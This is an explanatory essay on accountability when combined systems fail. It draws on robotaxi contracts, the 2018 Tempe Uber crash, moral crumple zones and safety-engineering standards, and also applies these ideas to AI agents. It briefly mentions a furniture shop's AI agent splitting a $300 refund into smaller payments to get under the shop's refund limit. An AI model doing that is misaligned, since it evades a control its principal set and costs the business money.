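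At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres every second, so after the update it travels about 1.3 metres further before it begins to brake. A car that would previously have stopped just short of a pedestrian, braking at 7 metres per second squared, now hits the pedestrian at nearly 10 mph (√(2 × 7 × 1.34) ≈ 4.3 metres per second). Usually the car has enough room that the extra distance makes no difference, so the fleet could run for months before it hurt anyone.

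The same crash could also have a more ordinary cause.

| Kind of failure | What happens | Who could find it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Defective part | The brakes take 400 milliseconds, above the carmaker's limit | The carmaker, by testing the brakes |
| Neglected duty | The carmaker promised to warn the vendor about brake changes and forgot | The carmaker, by checking its record of warnings |
| Interface failure | The brakes are within the limit, nobody promised a warning, and the software still assumes 100 milliseconds | Neither company |

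A contract can require the carmaker to warn the vendor. If the warning is then missed, the interface failure becomes a neglected duty. This is an improvement because somebody has the job of sending the warning and somebody else can check that it arrived.

AI agents can fail in the same way. The furniture shop's agent did when its new model split a $300 refund to get under the shop's limit.

### Section 3.6 of the Uber and Lucid agreement

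Uber and Lucid anticipated problems like this in their 2025 agreement, which Lucid published. Section 3.6 defines an "Interoperability Issue" as a failure arising from the interaction between Nuro's driving software and the car. To qualify, the failure must put the car in material breach of the agreement's "Requirements", which include the technical specifications, the law and the warranty. The software must not be the sole cause, and the failure must disappear when engineers remove the software from a car that otherwise meets the Requirements.

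Lucid will then "reasonably support" a root-cause analysis of the failure and share any findings that may help. Uber and Lucid divide responsibility for the correction "in proportion to the Parties' relative fault".

The clause prevents Lucid from ending the discussion by showing that the car passed its own tests. Removing the software is also a practical way to tell whether the fault is in the brake itself or in how the car and software work together. Few businesses would volunteer to help investigate a fault that might be theirs, so Lucid's written promise is useful.

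But the clause might not cover the brake example. If the specifications set a limit of 100 milliseconds, the slower brakes breach it with or without Nuro's software, so the car has a fault. If the specifications set no limit, the car may meet every Requirement, unless somebody can show it breaks a law. The clause works best when engineers foresaw enough of the problem to write a requirement about it, but many interface failures come from assumptions that nobody wrote down.

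Nuro's position is also unclear. It is not one of "the Parties", so the published formula gives it no share of the correction even if its software caused half the problem. Its separate contract with Lucid must require it to fix faults "caused by the ADS", but after a failure with two causes, Nuro could dispute whether its software was the decisive cause. Lucid redacted the steps before the investigation and the words after "relative fault", and either passage might address this.

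A further difficulty is that dividing the work by fault gives no answer when both companies behaved reasonably, since neither is at fault. Even when fault can be divided, the companies might argue about it while the cars still need repair. It would be safer to name a company that must fix the problem immediately and to settle the bill afterwards.

### The crash in Tempe

Uber had already dealt with two systems that could not work together when it was developing its own driving software. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself around Tempe, Arizona, with safety driver Rafaela Vasquez behind the wheel. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

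| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second |
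| About 1 | 43 mph | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | An alarm sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Vasquez begins to steer away |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's trainers used motorised dummies to prepare safety drivers for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Even inside a single company, what one team knows can fail to reach another.

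Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely, not just to make it less severe. By a rough calculation, slowing at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 21 mph if the brakes responded in 100 milliseconds, or to about 24 mph if they took 200 milliseconds.

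### Volvo's emergency braking

The XC90 came with Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both systems worked when a person drove the car, but Volvo had enabled Uber to design the test cars so that both switched off whenever Uber's software took over.

Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons why their systems, which could each work alone, could not safely work together. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system could misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize between braking commands from the two systems.

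Volvo later simulated what its systems would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes engaged 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly above 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to protect pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

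Uber and Volvo had regarded their two systems as incompatible, but they solved the problem within nine months once they had a strong enough reason. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking commands took priority. It resumed testing in December 2018 with Volvo's systems switched on.

The Tempe crash was only partly an interface failure. Both companies knew about the clash between their systems, and poor software design and inattention also contributed to the crash. The NTSB criticized Uber for switching off Volvo's protection without fully replacing it. Uber broke no federal standard by doing so, because none required emergency braking.

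### Uber's safety organisation

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience in safety management.

Uber had also weakened its checks on safety drivers. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

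Uber could therefore have used its existing equipment to discover the problem. Vasquez looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving that night, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. A supervisor who watched a few minutes of the recording would probably have noticed.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing causes.

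Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. An Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*, 2019), though law professor Bryant Walker Smith cautioned that the decision did not exonerate the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the television show played on another phone. They also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had removed the second employee.

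### The problem of many hands

The many-hands problem that Gardhouse and colleagues described in AI agents is an older idea. NEBHE's *A Tech Blame Game* credits the political scientist Dennis Thompson with naming it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisited the four barriers.

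The Tempe crash involved decisions by many people. Engineers chose the one-second delay, and others decided what the software should retain. Managers removed the second employee, Volvo made it possible to switch off its brakes, and Arizona did not require a safety application before testing. Each could point to another safeguard that should have prevented the crash.

Saying that no single company could see a failure can make responsibility seem less clear than it is. Investigators took 20 months to establish who had done what in Tempe, and they named Uber's failures in detail. Uber had a clear duty to supervise its drivers, however many other people were involved. A company should not be able to use the complexity of its own organisation as an excuse.

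Reinhart's *The many-hands and many-causes problems* distinguishes harm to which many people contributed from harm caused by an unexpected combination of factors. The brake update is an example of the second kind. Listing everybody involved would not help much, because none of them did anything obviously wrong. Clearer duties can help when many people contribute to a harm, but dealing with an unexpected combination requires somebody to examine the parts together.

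### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had limited control over the system. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

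One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. At one point, one pilot was pushing the controls forward while another pulled back, and the controls were not designed to show either pilot what the other was doing. News reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that regulators certified the autopilot as software, but no certificate covered its interaction with the crew. That interaction could therefore fail while the autopilot officially worked.

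Elish applies the idea to Tempe too. Within days of the crash, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

The comparison with Tempe is imperfect because Vasquez had more control than the term suggests. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. But it also described long periods of distraction as a typical result of watching a machine that rarely fails, and Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. It was reasonable to hold her responsible for ignoring the road, but Uber was also responsible for relying on one person for a task people are known to do badly.

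Operators do not always get the blame, as Elish acknowledges. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses. The public mostly learned about the accidents after investigators had traced them to the software, so the blame fell on the manufacturer rather than the technicians. This suggests that investigating thoroughly before assigning blame can protect operators.

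The website AIhub makes a different objection, that the idea covers only what happens after a failure and misses the work people do to prevent failures. For example, Waymo's remote staff confirm that its cars can cross some junctions where the traffic lights are out, but a passenger may credit the software alone. A driverless service has no safety driver to blame, so after a crash attention could shift to one of these remote workers, or to a depot employee who cleaned a sensor badly.

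### Engineering methods for shared systems

Engineers have several ways to look for interface failures before a crash. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems, uses a *development interface agreement* when a customer and a supplier share safety work. The agreement sets out which company does each task and what information they must exchange. A supplier that designs a part without knowing which car it will go into must record its assumptions, and the company that installs the part must check them.

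For the robotaxi, the agreement might state that the brakes will respond within 100 milliseconds at any temperature. The carmaker would have to warn the vendor before changing this, and the two would repeat a stopping test at 30 mph. These steps would be cheap and would prevent the crash in the example, but they would not help with an assumption that neither company had thought to record.

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, calls for a safety case covering the whole system, including its maintenance and use. Companies must argue that the combined product is safe instead of collecting a certificate for each part. The robotaxi's safety case would claim that the car can stop for a pedestrian when travelling at 30 mph, and would cite the brakes' response time as part of the evidence. The companies would also monitor the response time on the road. If it rose above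 100 milliseconds, they would know that the claim no longer held.

The agreement that Lucid published calls for Nuro's safety case to include evidence about combining the software with the car. It cites UL among the sources of industry standards, but it does not name UL 4600 or require Nuro to meet it. Nuro would struggle to keep the safety case up to date if Lucid did not tell it about changes to the car.

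Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that can reveal assumptions nobody recorded. She treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when no part breaks. Analysts draw a diagram showing what each company, regulator and machine controls and what feedback it receives. For every control action, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short. They then look for reasons the controller might rely on a false assumption. The table applies this method to the brake update.

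| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it needs | What could happen without the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brakes | How quickly the car slows after a command | It brakes too late |
| Carmaker | Brake updates | The vendor's timing assumptions | It releases an update that suits only human drivers |
| Vendor | Driving software | Notice of changes to the car | It keeps testing with the old brakes |
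| Operator | Whether a car leaves the depot | Which versions of both companies' software are installed | It sends out a combination nobody has tested |
| Regulator | Permission to run the service | Crashes and near misses, listed by software version | It sees several minor crashes with no apparent connection |

A simple safeguard for the case in the top row would be for the car to measure the time between each brake command and the start of braking, and alert both companies if it exceeded 100 milliseconds. This would work even if the carmaker forgot to warn the vendor or didn't know that the delay mattered.

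The method would also have found weaknesses at Uber, where managers had a camera pointed at each driver but rarely looked at the recordings. Its main drawbacks are that it takes skilled people a long time and that the result depends on how well they understand the system. It also does not show how likely each failure is, so companies need other evidence to decide which to address first.

### Inspectors who do not assign blame

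After a crash, somebody has to combine the companies' evidence. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles. Their purpose is to find out what happened and reduce the risk of it happening again, not to establish blame or liability.

Volvo, Uber and Arizona's transportation department all took part in the NTSB's Tempe investigation. The NTSB does not assign fault, and American law bars people from using its reports as evidence in claims for damages. Uber supplied the driving data and Volvo ran the simulations, so investigators could compare what Uber's software did with what Volvo's might have done, and give a more complete account than either company could have given alone.

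No-blame investigators cannot control how other people use their findings. News reports of Vasquez's sentencing cited the NTSB's conclusion that her inattention was the main cause. The NTSB also could not enforce its recommendations, and it published its report 20 months after the crash. A robotaxi company could release dozens of software updates in that time. British inspectors could reduce the delay by publishing urgent warnings as soon as they find a fault that might affect other cars. They should also investigate near misses, since an interface failure may cause many near misses before it injures anyone.

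### Records of what an agent did

An investigator can examine a car's brakes after a crash, but an AI agent may leave only scattered logs. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents keep a continuous record of who supplied each component and how it contributed to their actions. In its example, an agent has several add-on skills that each passed a safety review but break regulations when the agent combines them. No review of a single skill could have revealed this.

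They would divide responsibility according to two things. One is a party's *causal contribution*, the amount by which its part raised the probability of harm:

κ = Pr(harm with the party's part) − Pr(harm without it)

The other question is whether a reasonably informed company in that position should have foreseen the harm. A company that could not have foreseen it receives no share of the responsibility. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions, such as standards bodies or regulators, that had the power to close the gap but did not.

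Suppose the furniture shop's agent has a 10% chance of splitting an oversized refund, and either keeping the old model or limiting each customer's total refunds would reduce that chance to zero. The developer and the shop then each have a causal contribution of 10 percentage points. If both should have foreseen the problem, they share responsibility equally. If only the shop should have foreseen it, the developer bears no responsibility. If neither should have, all of the responsibility passes to institutions.

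The formula is clear about causes, but the hardest cases depend on judging what a company could have foreseen. Often neither company foresaw an interface failure, so both could escape responsibility for the failures that were hardest to spot. Hu and colleagues try to prevent this by asking what a company should have known instead of what it did know. Written assumptions therefore have a second use, because a developer that has read about the shop's refund limit can hardly argue that it couldn't have foreseen a conflict. The proposal also leaves open how much responsibility should go to institutions, although it fixes the ratio between the companies' shares.

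These probabilities would be difficult to calculate for a real agent, because somebody would have to work out what the agent would have done with a different component. Hu and colleagues suggest replaying the task with one part changed, and in preliminary experiments they estimated contributions while an agent was still running. Even without the calculation, a shared record of the model version, the rejected $300 request and the two smaller payments would let the shop and the developer see how the refund went wrong.

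Besides hidden combinations, agents can have problems with the individual skills they use. According to Hu and colleagues, more than 90% of the popular skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for agent add-ons, fail a security review. A business that uses such skills should probably start by checking each one.

### Secrecy, cost and who integrates

Companies have good reasons not to share everything. A vendor's code may be its most valuable asset, and a list of situations that confuse its cameras could help a rival or an attacker. Agents' records may also contain customers' private messages. But most interface problems can be solved without this much openness. The carmaker can learn that the software needs a brake response of 100 milliseconds without learning how it recognises a pedestrian. If a limitation is too sensitive to share, an outside tester could test the combined system and report only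 whether it passed.

Cost is a more serious obstacle because the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a vendor releases 12 versions of its software a year and supports three car models, each of which receives four updates. The 12 software versions and 12 car versions could form up to 144 combinations in a year. The companies cannot give all of them a full set of road tests. They could allow only a few combinations on the road at once and repeat just the tests that an update might affect. For example, they would repeat stopping tests after a brake update but not after a change to the seat heating.

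Hu and colleagues point out that testing a combination benefits every company involved but costs the one that does it, so each may reasonably decide to spend nothing. Carmakers traditionally solved this by combining their suppliers' parts themselves and selling the finished car, but Lucid has declined that role for the driving software.

Nuro is a reasonable choice to run the tests on the Lucid robotaxis, since it is already writing the safety case. Uber should pay for them, because it chose both companies and will earn money from the combined service. It also has the bargaining power to make both disclose their planned changes. Whoever runs the tests needs the right to hold back either company's update until the combination passes, with a faster procedure for urgent repairs.
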